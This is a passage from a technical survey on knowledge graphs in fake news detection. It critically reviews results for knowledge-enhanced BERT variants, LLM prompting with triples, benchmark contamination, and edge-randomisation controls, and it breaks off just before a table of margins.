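Many of the gains in the previous sections came from adding a graph to a small text network that had learned language only from labelled news. A pretrained language model has already learned from a large body of general text, much of it about people and places in the news, so a graph may have less to add. Early research on this question used BERT and RoBERTa, while more recent work gives large language models triples as evidence.

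### Four ways to put a graph into BERT

In an early controlled study published in 2022, Whitehouse and colleagues tested four models that combine BERT or RoBERTa with a knowledge graph before any training on fake news.

ERNIE adds a second encoder to BERT for entities. It finds them with TAGME, fetches each one's TransE vector e, and combines it with the vector w of the word that mentions it:

h = σ( W_w w + W_e e + b )

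The layer uses h to compute a new word vector and a new entity vector for the next layer. ERNIE keeps BERT's usual pretraining tasks and also learns to predict which entity belongs to which word.

KnowBert has an entity linker inside the network. The linker considers up to 30 candidate entities for each mention and averages their vectors, weighted by probability. The words of the text then attend to these averages. Suppose a statement mentions "Georgia", and the linker gives the US state a probability of 0.6 and the country 0.4. If their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), KnowBert uses (0.6, 0.4), which keeps some information about both. ERNIE accepts only one entity per mention, so a wrong choice leaves out the right entity's vector.

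KEPLER, the model introduced with the Wikidata5M dataset, learns from triples by adjusting RoBERTa's weights. It doesn't use the graph when it classifies a statement, and it runs as fast as RoBERTa. By comparison, K-ADAPTER adds 9% to 23% to the computation, KnowBert 40% to 87%, and ERNIE 111% to 131%.

K-ADAPTER leaves RoBERTa-large unchanged and adds small trainable networks called adapters. A factual adapter learns to predict relations between entities, using Wikipedia text matched to Wikidata triples. A linguistic adapter learns grammar by predicting which word each word in a sentence depends on, and it is a useful control because it learns no facts from a graph.

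### Results on two sets of short statements

Whitehouse and colleagues trained each model and its base model on LIAR and on the COVID-19 posts with the same settings. They ran every experiment five times, and the table gives the average accuracy in per cent. WordNet is a graph of word meanings linked by relations such as synonymy.

| Model | Added knowledge | LIAR | Change from base | COVID-19 posts | Change from base |
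|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 26.36 | | 97.51 | |
| ERNIE | Wikidata | 27.53 | +1.17 | 97.30 | −0.21 |
| KnowBert | Wikipedia entities | 27.64 | +1.28 | 97.37 | −0.14 |
| KnowBert | WordNet | 26.95 | +0.59 | 97.00 | −0.51 |
| KnowBert | Wikipedia entities and WordNet | 28.95 | +2.59 | 97.56 | +0.05 |
| RoBERTa-base | None | 26.71 | | 97.61 | |
| KEPLER | Wikidata | 26.77 | +0.06 | 97.58 | −0.03 |
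| RoBERTa-large | None | 27.36 | | 97.92 | |
| K-ADAPTER | Facts | 28.63 | +1.27 | 97.92 | 0.00 |
| K-ADAPTER | Grammar | 28.46 | +1.10 | 98.07 | +0.15 |
| K-ADAPTER | Facts and grammar | 27.45 | +0.09 | 98.11 | +0.19 |

All eight variants improved accuracy on LIAR. The largest gain, 2.59 points, amounts to about 33 of the roughly 1,270 test statements, while KEPLER's gain amounts to less than one statement. Another text classifier had already reached 34.5% accuracy without a knowledge base.

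The gains on LIAR were statistically significant for three models: KnowBert with both sources and the two versions of K-ADAPTER with a single adapter. The published averages and spreads suggest that ERNIE and KnowBert with Wikipedia entities also beat BERT reliably. Since their gains were not among the significant ones, the significance test may have compared every model with RoBERTa-large, the best of the base models. The test accounts for variation between training runs but not for the choice of test statements. An accuracy of 27% on a test set of this size has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the smaller gains might not recur on new statements.

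Only three variants improved on the COVID-19 posts, and the best one classified about four more of the 2,140 posts correctly than its base model. All three include linguistic knowledge, from WordNet or the grammar adapter. Whitehouse (2024) notes in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* that no model using only Wikidata did better than its base model on this dataset. There was little room for improvement, because cues such as web links helped the base models, which made only about 50 errors.

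### Do the gains come from facts?

The K-ADAPTER results make it doubtful that facts explain the improvement on LIAR. Teaching RoBERTa-large grammar helped almost as much as teaching it facts, a difference of about two statements. Using both adapters together removed nearly all the gain. If the factual adapter had helped by supplying facts the classifier needed, adding grammar should not have cancelled the benefit.

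Extra training is another possible explanation. ERNIE and KnowBert continued pretraining on text linked to entities, and K-ADAPTER has additional parameters. Whitehouse and colleagues did not test base models that had the same extra text or parameters but lacked the added knowledge, so they cannot separate the effect of the knowledge from that of the extra text or parameters.

Entity linking matters, at least for KnowBert. When Whitehouse and colleagues restricted the version with both sources to one candidate per mention, its accuracy on LIAR fell from 28.95% to 27.31%, slightly below ERNIE's. Keeping several candidates therefore accounted for about 21 correct answers, well over half of the gain. This could be because the right entity is often not the linker's top-ranked candidate, or because a mixture of related entities gives the classifier more general information about the topic.

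In the COVID-19 posts, the entities ERNIE linked most often included "https" and "twitter". COVID-19 was missing because the graph predates the disease. In LIAR, which is three years older than the posts, the most common entities looked relevant. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that a knowledge base helps if it is relevant and current. The contrast between the two datasets fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because they also differ in topic, style and difficulty.

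They also describe a post that KnowBert classified correctly and BERT did not. The post explains that a DNA vaccine injects genetic material so that cells make proteins like those of a virus. KnowBert linked "DNA", "genetic material" and "cells" to the right entries. These links may have helped, but no entry in the example describes how DNA vaccines work, and the two models could disagree on one post for many other reasons.

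### A graph of neighbours beside BERT

KAPALM, the detector from Ma and colleagues, works on whole articles and uses the connections between their entities. It keeps the graph outside the language model, BERT-base, although its full name is "Knowledge Graph Enhanced Language Model". Each entity's node starts with BERT's vector for the entity's name. An extra node starts with BERT's vector for the article and has an edge to every entity the article mentions. A graph attention network then updates all the vectors without using the names of the relations. If the graph contains (Hans von Storch, occupation, climatologist), the network receives the two names and the edge between them, but not the relation "occupation".

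Ma and colleagues trained BERT in three ways. They froze its weights, updated all of them, or froze them and trained an adapter in each layer:

h′ = h + ReLU( h W_down ) W_up

W_down reduces the number of dimensions in the vector h and W_up restores it, so an adapter has few weights to learn. The table shows F1 on fake articles, in per cent.

| Training of BERT | PolitiFact, no graph | PolitiFact, graph | GossipCop, no graph | GossipCop, graph |
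|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 61.0 | 87.3 | 58.8 | 51.0 |
| All weights updated | 87.4 | 90.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Adapters | not reported | 91.3 | not reported | 71.7 |

The cleanest comparison is in the middle row, where adding the graph to a fully trained BERT raised F1 by 2.7 points on PolitiFact and 0.8 on GossipCop. But the graph branch also adds trainable layers, which can have a large effect. With BERT frozen, adding the graph raised F1 by 26 points on PolitiFact and lowered it by 8 on GossipCop. Frozen BERT alone scored slightly below the 62.7 that labelling every PolitiFact article fake would give, so most of the 26-point gain probably came from the extra layers. Ma and colleagues do not report a control that replaces the neighbours with random entities, which would have kept the layers but removed the knowledge.

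The KAPALM paper also presents the model as useful when labelled articles are scarce. With only two training articles, KAPALM scored 52.8 on PolitiFact and 42.3 on GossipCop, well above the fully trained BERT's 38.9 and 34.9 but below the 62.7 and 47.6 that labelling every article fake would score. It first beat that baseline with 16 training articles on PolitiFact and 100 on GossipCop. Its lead over the fully trained BERT was 1.4 points on PolitiFact and 1.2 on GossipCop with 100 articles, and 4.0 and 1.0 on the full datasets.

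### Triples in the prompt of a large language model

A large language model can use a triple as a line of text, without entity vectors. DYNAMO, the system that adds triples from news it classifies as true, works this way. For each sub-question, the language model selects five triples from all those that contain one of the question's entities, and DYNAMO puts them in the prompt.

Jin and colleagues tested the graph with three language models, both inside DYNAMO and by asking the models directly whether a claim is true. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

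| Method | Hover, no graph | Hover, graph | Feverous, no graph | Feverous, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, direct question | 50.0 | 51.7 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Flan-T5-XL, direct question | 57.1 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, direct question | 57.9 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 60.9 |
| DYNAMO with LLaMA-13B | 52.4 | 54.4 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| DYNAMO with Flan-T5-XL | 59.6 | 60.8 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| DYNAMO with Phi-3-mini | 60.1 | 62.5 | 60.4 | 61.7 |

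The graph helped in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 points and 1.4 on average. It helped slightly more inside DYNAMO than with direct questions (1.8 points versus 1.1). One likely reason is that a sub-question mentions fewer entities than the whole claim, so the five triples are more likely to include the right one.

These gains are small, given that Jin and colleagues built the graph from the two datasets' own evidence sentences, which annotators had chosen because they settle the claims. Accuracy still stayed below 66%. Triple extraction may have lost the deciding detail, the ranking may have missed it, or the models, which are small and old by current standards, may have failed to use it. Giving the models the original sentences would have helped to separate these causes.

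The main results table is also inconsistent. On Hover, DYNAMO's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 72% of the test items were true, but Phi-3-mini's figures imply 60%. If 72% is right, labelling every item true would be more accurate than DYNAMO.

The closest comparison with retrieved text is CoRAG, which searches for documents as it runs. With Phi-3-mini, CoRAG was 54.4% accurate on Hover and 60.3% on Feverous, while asking the model directly with triples gave 58.5% and 60.9%. This doesn't show that triples are better than text, because CoRAG had to find its evidence, whereas the graph was built from sentences that annotators had already selected. CoRAG also handles questions and answers differently.

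Giving a language model more graph facts does not necessarily help. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning through Evolution*, argue that a raw graph of how a story spread overloads the model with long, noisy paths. Their system searches for a few useful types of path and gives the model only those. DYNAMO's limit of five triples has the same purpose.

### Agents with several kinds of evidence

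More recent systems use triples alongside web searches. *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection* (Bukke, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes AMPEND-LS, which runs on GPT-4o mini. It reduces an article to one claim and collects three kinds of evidence: web pages that match the claim, pages that contain the article's picture, and triples from Wikidata, DBpedia and Google's knowledge graph. Copies of the language model, acting as a supervisor, a journalist, a lawyer and a scientist, then ask questions about the claim, and another copy answers from the evidence.

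The language model then gives a verdict with a short justification. A small classifier, DistilRoBERTa, receives the article, a summary of the picture and the justification, and assigns the final label. AMPEND-LS reached 92.2% accuracy on PolitiFact and 93.4% on GossipCop. With only the evidence module, accuracy was 74.3% on PolitiFact and 79.7% on GossipCop, and with only the questioning agents it was 79.9% and 83.1%.

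None of these tests removes only the triples, and the design gives them a minor role. AMPEND-LS scores each web page it finds through text and pictures for its similarity to the claim, its site's reputation and its date, then adds up the scores for and against the claim. The formula leaves out triples, so they can affect the verdict only through the agents' answers. Bukke and colleagues give (NASA, foundedBy, U.S. Government) as an example of a triple. Such a fact could expose a mistake about NASA's origins, but it would rarely show whether a news story about the agency is true.

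Wei, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity*, provide a clearer measurement for retrieved text. Their detector, EASE, searches the web instead of using a graph. It uses the search results if a trained evaluator classifies them as sufficient evidence. Otherwise it uses a language model's own reasoning, or the article's tone if that reasoning also fails the evaluator's check.

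Wei and colleagues tested EASE on three older datasets and on RealTimeNews-25, a new collection of 3,487 items from June 2024 to September 2025. Its real articles come from outlets such as the BBC and NBC. A language model made the fake ones by changing names, places, dates or style, and people checked that each contained an error. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Part removed from EASE | RealTimeNews-25 | Weibo | Weibo-21 | GossipCop |
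|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 90.4 |
| Retrieved text | 60.1 | 89.8 | 94.0 | 86.6 |
| Language model's reasoning | 65.7 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 88.1 |
| Tone | 65.9 | 91.6 | 93.1 | 89.1 |

Removing retrieved text lowered performance by 15.5 points on the recent news but by only 2 to 4 on the older datasets. Outside evidence therefore seems much more valuable for recent events. However, part of the drop may come from disrupting a system designed for three sources, since removing tone, which is weak evidence about truth, also lowered performance by almost 10 points on the recent items.

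Older content-based detectors did very badly on RealTimeNews-25. One that scored 89.5% on GossipCop scored only 50.1% on RealTimeNews-25, where labelling every article real would score 56.3%. Wei and colleagues attribute such drops to poor generalisation to new events. The way they made the fake articles probably also contributed, because an altered BBC report can keep the style of a real one.

None of these experiments compares triples with retrieved text using the same model and the same article. The drop of 15.5 points is therefore not directly comparable to DYNAMO's average gain of 1.4 points, which comes from different models and from single claims.

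### When the model has already seen the test

A language model may score well on a benchmark because its training text included the benchmark. LIAR and FakeNewsNet have been public since 2017 and 2018, and fact-checkers' verdicts on the same stories are also online. A model may have learned that a particular story is false without being able to judge a new one.

To measure this, Xu and Yan (2025) deliberately leaked test material to GPT-4o mini through additional training in *TripleFact*. The name refers to a set of three tests, not to knowledge graph triples, although Bukke and colleagues describe it as a method that uses triples. One test uses 200 news stories that Xu and Yan wrote in the style of recent fact-checks. Another uses claims from current posts on X, with web pages as evidence. The third takes statements from an updated version of LIAR and replaces real names with invented ones,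 such as "VaxGen" for Pfizer. The table shows the scores when Xu and Yan leaked as much of each kind of material as possible.

| Leaked material | Written stories | Current claims | Accuracy with invented names minus accuracy with real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.62 | +0.03 |
| Other texts on the same topics | 0.42 | 0.57 | +0.02 |
| Information about the benchmark | 0.47 | 0.56 | −0.05 |
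| Test items | 0.47 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| Test items with labels | 0.52 | 0.85 | −0.18 |

Leaking the labels raised the score on current claims by 23 points, far more than any graph added in a comparison with a fully trained language model. That score multiplies accuracy by the share of answers that cite at least three sources, so a small part of the increase may come from more citations. Changing only the names in the claims can reveal memorisation. The last column shows that, after training on the labelled statements, the model was 18 points less accurate when the names changed.

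The table shows little evidence that related texts are a problem when they don't contain the test items. But Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *SSA* that this subtler contamination is as harmful as direct leaks and that researchers have largely neglected it.

The effect of contamination, where a language model has seen test material during training, depends on the baseline. If researchers test the same model with and without a graph, contamination raises both scores and leaves fewer errors for the graph to correct, so the graph may look less useful than it would on new articles. If they compare a recent language model that uses triples with an older detector that uses neither a language model nor triples, the higher score from contamination can be mistaken for a benefit of the new system.

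Web searches can leak labels too. A search for a claim that PolitiFact debunked years ago may return the PolitiFact article with the verdict. Bukke and colleagues don't describe any step to exclude such pages from their search. To prevent such leaks, Wei and colleagues hid the original source of each item in RealTimeNews-25 from their search.

### Tests with new claims

A benchmark can avoid most leaks by using events that occurred after the models' training. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this and adds new claims every month. The first edition covers 737 events from November 2025 and has 4,392 claims, which a language model wrote and people checked. Each claim comes with short background notes and dated text evidence. The best of the 22 language models tested reached 72.4%.

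LiveFact also has a version in which every claim, its evidence and its notes use invented names. The contamination score combines the loss in accuracy with the share of verdicts that change:

score = (accuracy with real names − accuracy with invented names) × share of changed verdicts × 100

If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.74 and 15% of the verdicts change, the score is 0.06 × 0.15 × 100 = 0.9. Multiplying the accuracy drop by the share of changed verdicts makes the score higher for a model that reverses many verdicts when only the names change.

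This check would not suit a detector that relies on an external graph. Wikidata has no entries for invented people, so the detector would lose its legitimate background knowledge along with anything it had memorised.

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) reports that models can verify many recent claims from facts that predate their training cutoff, and that this can shift F1 by up to 11.34 points and change the ranking of systems. This is a flaw in a test of reasoning from new evidence, but it is useful in a working detector, and a knowledge graph would help with these claims.

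### Stored knowledge and an updatable graph

The argument that a language model makes a graph redundant is strongest for stable, well-known facts. Wei and colleagues give the example of an article about a march in "Alaskan", supposedly the capital of Venezuela. EASE found no useful evidence on the web, but its language model supplied the correct capital, Caracas, and EASE labelled the article fake. The triple (Caracas, is the capital of, Venezuela) would have supported the same verdict without adding any information. The case for a graph is stronger for obscure facts, which may appear only once or twice in a model's training data, or not at all.

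Only some designs let operators update the graph without retraining the model, though this is the benefit usually cited, including by Whitehouse and colleagues. DYNAMO can use a new triple immediately because the triple enters the prompt as text. KEPLER and K-ADAPTER store what they learned in their weights, so a new fact requires more training. ERNIE looks up entities at run time, but a new entity needs a vector that fits those it was trained with. Retraining TransE from scratch to produce one would change all the vectors, and ERNIE's learned weights would no longer suit them.

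The graph must also be more recent than the model. LiveFact (Xu et al.) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has knowledge up to August 2025, six years later than the snapshot behind Wikidata5M. The language model would therefore be the newer source on recent events.

DYNAMO is the only system here with a direct test of updating the graph. Adding triples from one part of Hover raised accuracy on the next part from 62.7% to 64.0%. These figures are consistent with a test set of 300 items, which would make the gain four items. Jin and colleagues grouped the data so that each part contained claims about the same events, which should favour the update.

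Retrieved text can be just as current as a graph. Jin and colleagues prefer a graph because web pages can be unreliable, noisy and slow to search, but their new triples also come from news texts, and extracting them can introduce further errors. They acknowledge that a fact with a time and a place is hard to express as one relation between two entities, so they extract additional triples for events.

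LiveFact suggests how quickly a graph would need to change. Its annotators judged whether the evidence available at different times was enough to decide each claim. Of the 2,903 claims they could decide three days after the headline, they could already decide 24% using evidence from at least three days before the headline, and 96% using evidence available by the day of the headline. A graph with only the older facts could therefore help with at most about a quarter of these claims. For the rest, a person or program would have to extract the new facts on the day the story appeared, from the same reports that a text search could return directly.

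## Do the graph's connections matter, or only its node features?

If adding a graph makes a detector more accurate, the improvement could come from the node vectors, the edges between nodes, or the extra trainable layers. Most of the experiments described so far removed all three together. Separating their effects requires controls that change only one at a time.

### Five controls

| Control | What changes | If accuracy holds | If accuracy falls |
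|---|---|---|---|
| Same features, no graph | A perceptron receives the average of the node vectors | The edges add nothing useful | The edges help, or the graph network is better for another reason |
| Edge randomisation | Random edges replace the real ones, and the node vectors stay | It doesn't matter which nodes are connected | The real connections carry useful information |
| Feature shuffling | The node vectors move to random nodes, and the edges stay | The graph's size or shape predicts the label | The classifier needs the vectors |
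| Random entity vectors | Each entity gets a fixed random vector | The vectors work as name tags | The trained vectors carry useful information about the entities |
| Descriptions in place of triples | Text about the same entities replaces the graph's facts | Text about the entities is enough | Triples contain something the text lacks |

(A multilayer perceptron, or perceptron for short, is a network of ordinary layers with no edges.)

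Researchers can retrain the network on a graph with randomised edges to learn whether it needs the real ones, or randomise the edges after training to learn whether the trained network relies on them. A network may rely on its edges for information it could also have learned from the node vectors, in which case accuracy falls in the second test but not in the first.

Published results suggest that the text of entity descriptions matters more than the graph's connections. CompareNet lost only 0.31 points without its triples, and in DEAP-FAKED, Wikipedia descriptions did almost as well as graph vectors on the larger dataset. But neither experiment kept the entities the same and changed only their connections.

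### Random edges in graphs of reposts

Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, applied three of these controls to graphs of how stories spread on Twitter. The root of each graph is a news article, and the other nodes represent the users who retweeted or replied. They used 5,464 graphs from GossipCop, averaging 58 nodes, and 314 from PolitiFact, averaging 131. About half the stories in each set are fake. Every node has a BERT vector of 768 numbers, computed without the edges.

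They trained five graph networks. GCN and GAT are the standard designs. GraphSAGE averages the vectors of a sample of each node's neighbours. GCNFN applies two attention layers and then joins the result to the text features again. GNNCL merges nodes into clusters in stages until one vector remains. The perceptron averages a graph's node vectors and passes the result through two layers.

Karn and Jensen used ten-fold cross-validation. The paper's text and its results table give different accuracies for several models. The table below lists both in per cent, with the 95% confidence intervals from the paper's table.

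| Model | GossipCop, paper's table | GossipCop, paper's text | PolitiFact, paper's table | PolitiFact, paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 91.2 ± 1.7 | not given | 70.5 ± 10.7 | not given |
| GAT | 91.5 ± 3.9 | 95.26 | 82.1 ± 4.3 | not given |
| GraphSAGE | 91.7 ± 1.8 | 95.54 | 76.3 ± 8.6 | not given |
| GNNCL | 91.2 ± 6.3 | not given | 80.7 ± 7.8 | not given |
| GCNFN | 96.1 ± 1.6 | 96.06 | 82.7 ± 5.5 | 82.71 |
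| Perceptron | 90.8 ± 3.0 | 93.87 | 74.3 ± 7.4 | 80.93 |

Karn and Jensen write that the perceptron comes within one or two points of the graph networks. That roughly fits the figures in the text, where GCNFN leads the perceptron by 2.2 points on GossipCop and 1.8 on PolitiFact. In the table, however, GCNFN leads by 5.3 and 8.4 points, and the two models' intervals on GossipCop do not overlap. This lead may not come from the edges, because GCNFN uses the text features twice. The other four networks are a better test, and in the table they beat the perceptron on GossipCop by less than a point.

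The results on PolitiFact are less clear. In the table, GAT beats the perceptron by 7.8 points, but GCN does worse than it. Each fold has only about 31 graphs, so misclassifying one more graph lowers a fold's accuracy by about three points.

Karn and Jensen then rewired the edges at random and retrained the networks. On GossipCop, accuracy stayed above 90% for every model they list. On PolitiFact, it was well above 70% for most. They conclude that structure plays a negligible role. But these thresholds are loose. GCNFN could have lost six percentage points on GossipCop and stayed above 90%, and a network with 82% accuracy on PolitiFact before the rewiring could have lost almost ten.

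Shuffling the features hurt performance far more. Karn and Jensen shuffled the node vectors across the whole dataset, which kept each graph's shape but separated its vectors from its label. On GossipCop, GAT and GraphSAGE then did no better than guessing. GCN and GNNCL still reached about 80%, which they attribute to differences in size or density between the graphs of fake and real stories. So the graphs' shape does contain information about the label, but the BERT vectors make it mostly unnecessary.

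### Why random edges cost so little

Most of the graphs are close to a star with the article in the middle, so a graph network has few longer paths to use. On average, the article has an edge to 77% of the other nodes in GossipCop and 61% in PolitiFact.

In a perfect star, the main thing the edges reveal is which node is the article. Take a star with 58 nodes, one GCN layer with the standard formula, and an average over all the nodes at the end. Before any non-linear function, the pooled vector is a weighted sum of the original node vectors. The article's total weight is

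1/58 + 57/√(58 × 2) ≈ 5.31

and each of the other 57 nodes has a weight of

1/2 + 1/√(58 × 2) ≈ 0.59

The article therefore contributes 5.31 / (5.31 + 57 × 0.59), or about 14%, of the result, compared with 1.7% in the perceptron's plain average. Random edges remove most of this extra weight. If accuracy hardly changes, the vectors of the users who shared the story must predict the label well enough without the extra weight on the article.

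Karn and Jensen also created artificial graphs to check that the networks could use structure when it mattered. Graphs in one class were densely connected cliques, and those in the other were stars. Each node had 32 numbers, and the researchers varied how much these revealed about the class.

| Node features | Perceptron | Graph networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different for each class | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
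| The same features, shuffled across graphs | Chance | Fairly stable |
| Right class 80% of the time, corrupted 20% | Worse than the graph networks | Better, by up to 20 points in the noisy or shuffled tests |
| Pure noise | Chance | Much better, with GAT highest |

The graph networks had a clear advantage only when the features were weak or misleading. However, this is a very easy test of whether a network can use graph structure. A clique of ten nodes has 45 edges and a star of ten has nine, so counting edges would separate the classes. The result doesn't show that a network could learn from the much subtler differences between two sets of facts about politicians.

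### What carries over to entity graphs

Detectors with entity graphs also start from informative vectors, often from a pretrained language model, so they need a baseline that feeds the average of those vectors to a perceptron. DEAP-FAKED is already close to this baseline because it averages its entity vectors and builds no graph of the article.

The finding that edges hardly matter does not apply as directly to Wikidata, where neighbourhoods are not stars centred on an article and edges are labelled with relations. A vector for someone who shared a story may also reflect the kind of stories they share, whereas a Wikidata vector for Barack Obama is the same whatever an article claims about him. If entity features are weaker evidence, Karn and Jensen's results on artificial graphs suggest that connections could matter more.

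Randomising only the edges of the small graph built for each article is not a full test, because TransE and ComplEx vectors already reflect each entity's edges in the external graph. A full test would also rewire the external graph and retrain the embeddings. Edge randomisation is impossible for the fully connected sentence graph from Vaibhav and colleagues, because every pair of sentences already has an edge.

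### A study with large gains for graphs

Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection*. They compared graph networks with logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a perceptron on seven datasets in English, Indonesian and Polish. One of the datasets, ISOT, has about 45,000 articles, with real news from Reuters and fake news from unreliable websites.

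All the models received the same TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many documents. Each node in the graph is a whole text, with edges to the two or five others that have the most similar TF-IDF vectors. Because its edges come only from these features, the graph contains no entities or outside knowledge. It can still help by mixing each text's vector with those of similar texts.

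The best graph network had a higher F1 than every baseline on all seven datasets. On ISOT it scored 96.8, compared with 73.2 for the perceptron, a far larger gap than any Karn and Jensen found.

The baseline scores look faulty. On ISOT, the perceptron's F1 has a standard deviation of 32.0 points across runs, while the best graph network's is 0.2. For every baseline on all seven datasets, the standard deviation is between 41% and 44% of the mean. Models as different as logistic regression and a perceptron would not normally vary by the same proportion on seven unrelated datasets.

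The area under the ROC curve (AUC), also in the same table, helps narrow down the problem. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random fake article higher than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. On ISOT, the perceptron's AUC averages 78.7% with a standard deviation of 34.5 points. If every run had scored between 50% and 100%, the standard deviation would have been below 30 points. Some runs must therefore have scored far below 50%, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

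A likely explanation is that failed runs were averaged in as zeros. If one run in six scored zero and the others were equal, the standard deviation would be 45% of the mean, close to the reported proportions. The perceptron's remaining runs on ISOT would then average an F1 of about 88. That is still lower than the scores other researchers obtained with simple classifiers, so failed runs may not be the only problem.

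The selection of results also favours the graph networks. For each dataset, Kuntur and colleagues report the configuration with the highest mean F1, after varying the type of network, the number of neighbours and whether they used a short pretraining phase. They describe no similar search for the baselines. They also seem to have selected the amount of training data this way, since each headline score equals the highest in a separate table for 10%, 20% and 30% of the data. On LIAR, the highest score came from the 10% sample. Choosing the best of several results inflates a score most when the runs vary widely, so this matters more on LIAR, where the standard deviation is 5.8 points, than on ISOT.

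### Simple classifiers on the same datasets

Independent experiments provide a better baseline. In *Strengthening False Information Propagation Detection*, Karim, Asad and Azam (2024) reached an F1 of 99.5 on ISOT with a linear SVM trained on TF-IDF features. Kuntur and colleagues report 69.1 for the same kind of classifier and features.

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) removed duplicate articles and the name "Reuters" from ISOT, which makes the task slightly harder. Logistic regression on 5,000 TF-IDF terms, the same number Kuntur and colleagues used, still had an F1 of 98.4. With the default vocabulary of 50,000 terms and only 543 training articles, it scored 93.3, about 20 points above Kuntur and colleagues' perceptron.

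Results without a graph exist for three of the other datasets. On the COVID-19 posts, Patwa and colleagues reached 93.3 with an SVM, and *Constraint 2021* (2021) reports 95.7 for a linear SVM on the validation posts. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) tested naive Bayes, a simple probability model, on LIAR. For WELFake, a collection of 72,000 articles, *Dac-Fake* (2025) lists a result from a classifier that used word embeddings and linguistic features instead of TF-IDF. The table compares F1 scores, except that the independent WELFake result is accuracy.

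| Dataset | Best graph network (Kuntur and colleagues) | Perceptron (Kuntur and colleagues) | Independent result without a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 96.8 | 73.2 | 98.4 to 99.5 |
| COVID-19 posts | 90.5 | 74.9 | 93.3 |
| WELFake | 91.9 | 66.8 | 96.7 |
| LIAR | 59.2 | 48.1 | 57 to 59 |

The graph networks score lower than the independent results on three datasets and about the same on LIAR. The comparison is inexact because the studies split and cleaned the data differently, and Kuntur and colleagues may have used another COVID-19 collection of similar size. They describe LIAR as a six-class task, but a score of 59 suggests that they merged the grades into two classes, as the 2019 study did. However, these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about 30 points between two linear SVMs on ISOT.

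Other research on text classification also casts doubt on the need for such graphs. *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification* (Galke and Scherp, 2021) found that a perceptron with a wide hidden layer and plain word counts beat two graph networks, TextGCN and HeteGCN, when the test documents were not part of the training graph. The perceptron did about as well as a third graph network, HyperGAT, and fine-tuned BERT beat all four models.

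### Controls on entity graphs

No one seems to have published a test of an entity-graph fake news detector with randomised edges or random entity vectors. In the closest experiment, La and colleagues gave KGAlign randomly chosen neighbours, which cancelled the benefit of its entity vectors. Choosing different neighbours changes the nodes as well as the edges, so the result suggests that relevant entities help more than irrelevant ones but does not show whether their connections matter.

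Researchers have run the missing controls on other tasks. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested language models that receive knowledge about the entities in a text. These included ERNIE and KnowBert, which Whitehouse and colleagues used on LIAR. They replaced the matching knowledge with a random item from the same knowledge base, during both fine-tuning and testing, and ran each experiment five times. In another version, they replaced it with random noise.

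On a task that assigns types to entities, ERNIE's F1 was 75.3 with the right entities, 75.4 with random ones and 75.1 with noise, compared with 73.6 for BERT without added knowledge. On a word-meaning task, KnowBert's accuracy was 69.5% with matching knowledge and 69.3% with random knowledge. Across 12 datasets, the differences were mostly below one point.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the models treat all the injected knowledge as noise, which can make training more robust. ERNIE's earlier pretraining with real entities may also have improved its text encoder, since the control changed only the later stage. Either explanation could apply to the small gains on LIAR, though nobody has repeated the test there. Fu and colleagues report that matching knowledge did help once they replaced the large graphs with a smaller graph of general concepts, so the content can matter when a model is able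 to use it.

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) changed the graph's edges. They tested two networks, RN and MHGRN, that answer multiple-choice questions using BERT and ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. They trained the networks on the real graph, then altered it without retraining them. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent on two sets of questions, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

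| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Every edge rewired | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Random entity and relation vectors | 53.0 | 54.0 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| Graph vector replaced by zeros | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

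On CommonsenseQA, rewiring removed the whole benefit of the graph. On OpenBookQA, rewiring lowered the score by at most a point, and deleting almost every edge lowered it by even less. This may be because CommonsenseQA's questions are based on ConceptNet, so the graph's edges often lead from question to answer. Fake news datasets are not based on Wikidata in this way, so OpenBookQA is the closer comparison, although answering a question and labelling an article are very different tasks.

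In the last row, zeros replace the graph's output, but both networks still beat the version without a graph on OpenBookQA, by 2.8 and 4.4 points. More than half of the graph's apparent benefit therefore remained when it supplied no information about the question. Training with a graph must have changed the rest of the network. Comparing an entity-graph detector with a text-only baseline cannot reveal this, so the detector needs a control that keeps every layer and removes only the knowledge.

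### How large a gain can a test set detect?

Many of the gains from entity graphs amount to only a few articles. Another sample of articles of the same kind would give a somewhat different score, and the usual 95% margin for an accuracy p on n articles is

margin = 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

For CompareNet on SLN, p is 0.892 and n is 360, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.892 × 0.108 / 360), or 3.2 percentage points. The table gives the margins for several of the main claims.

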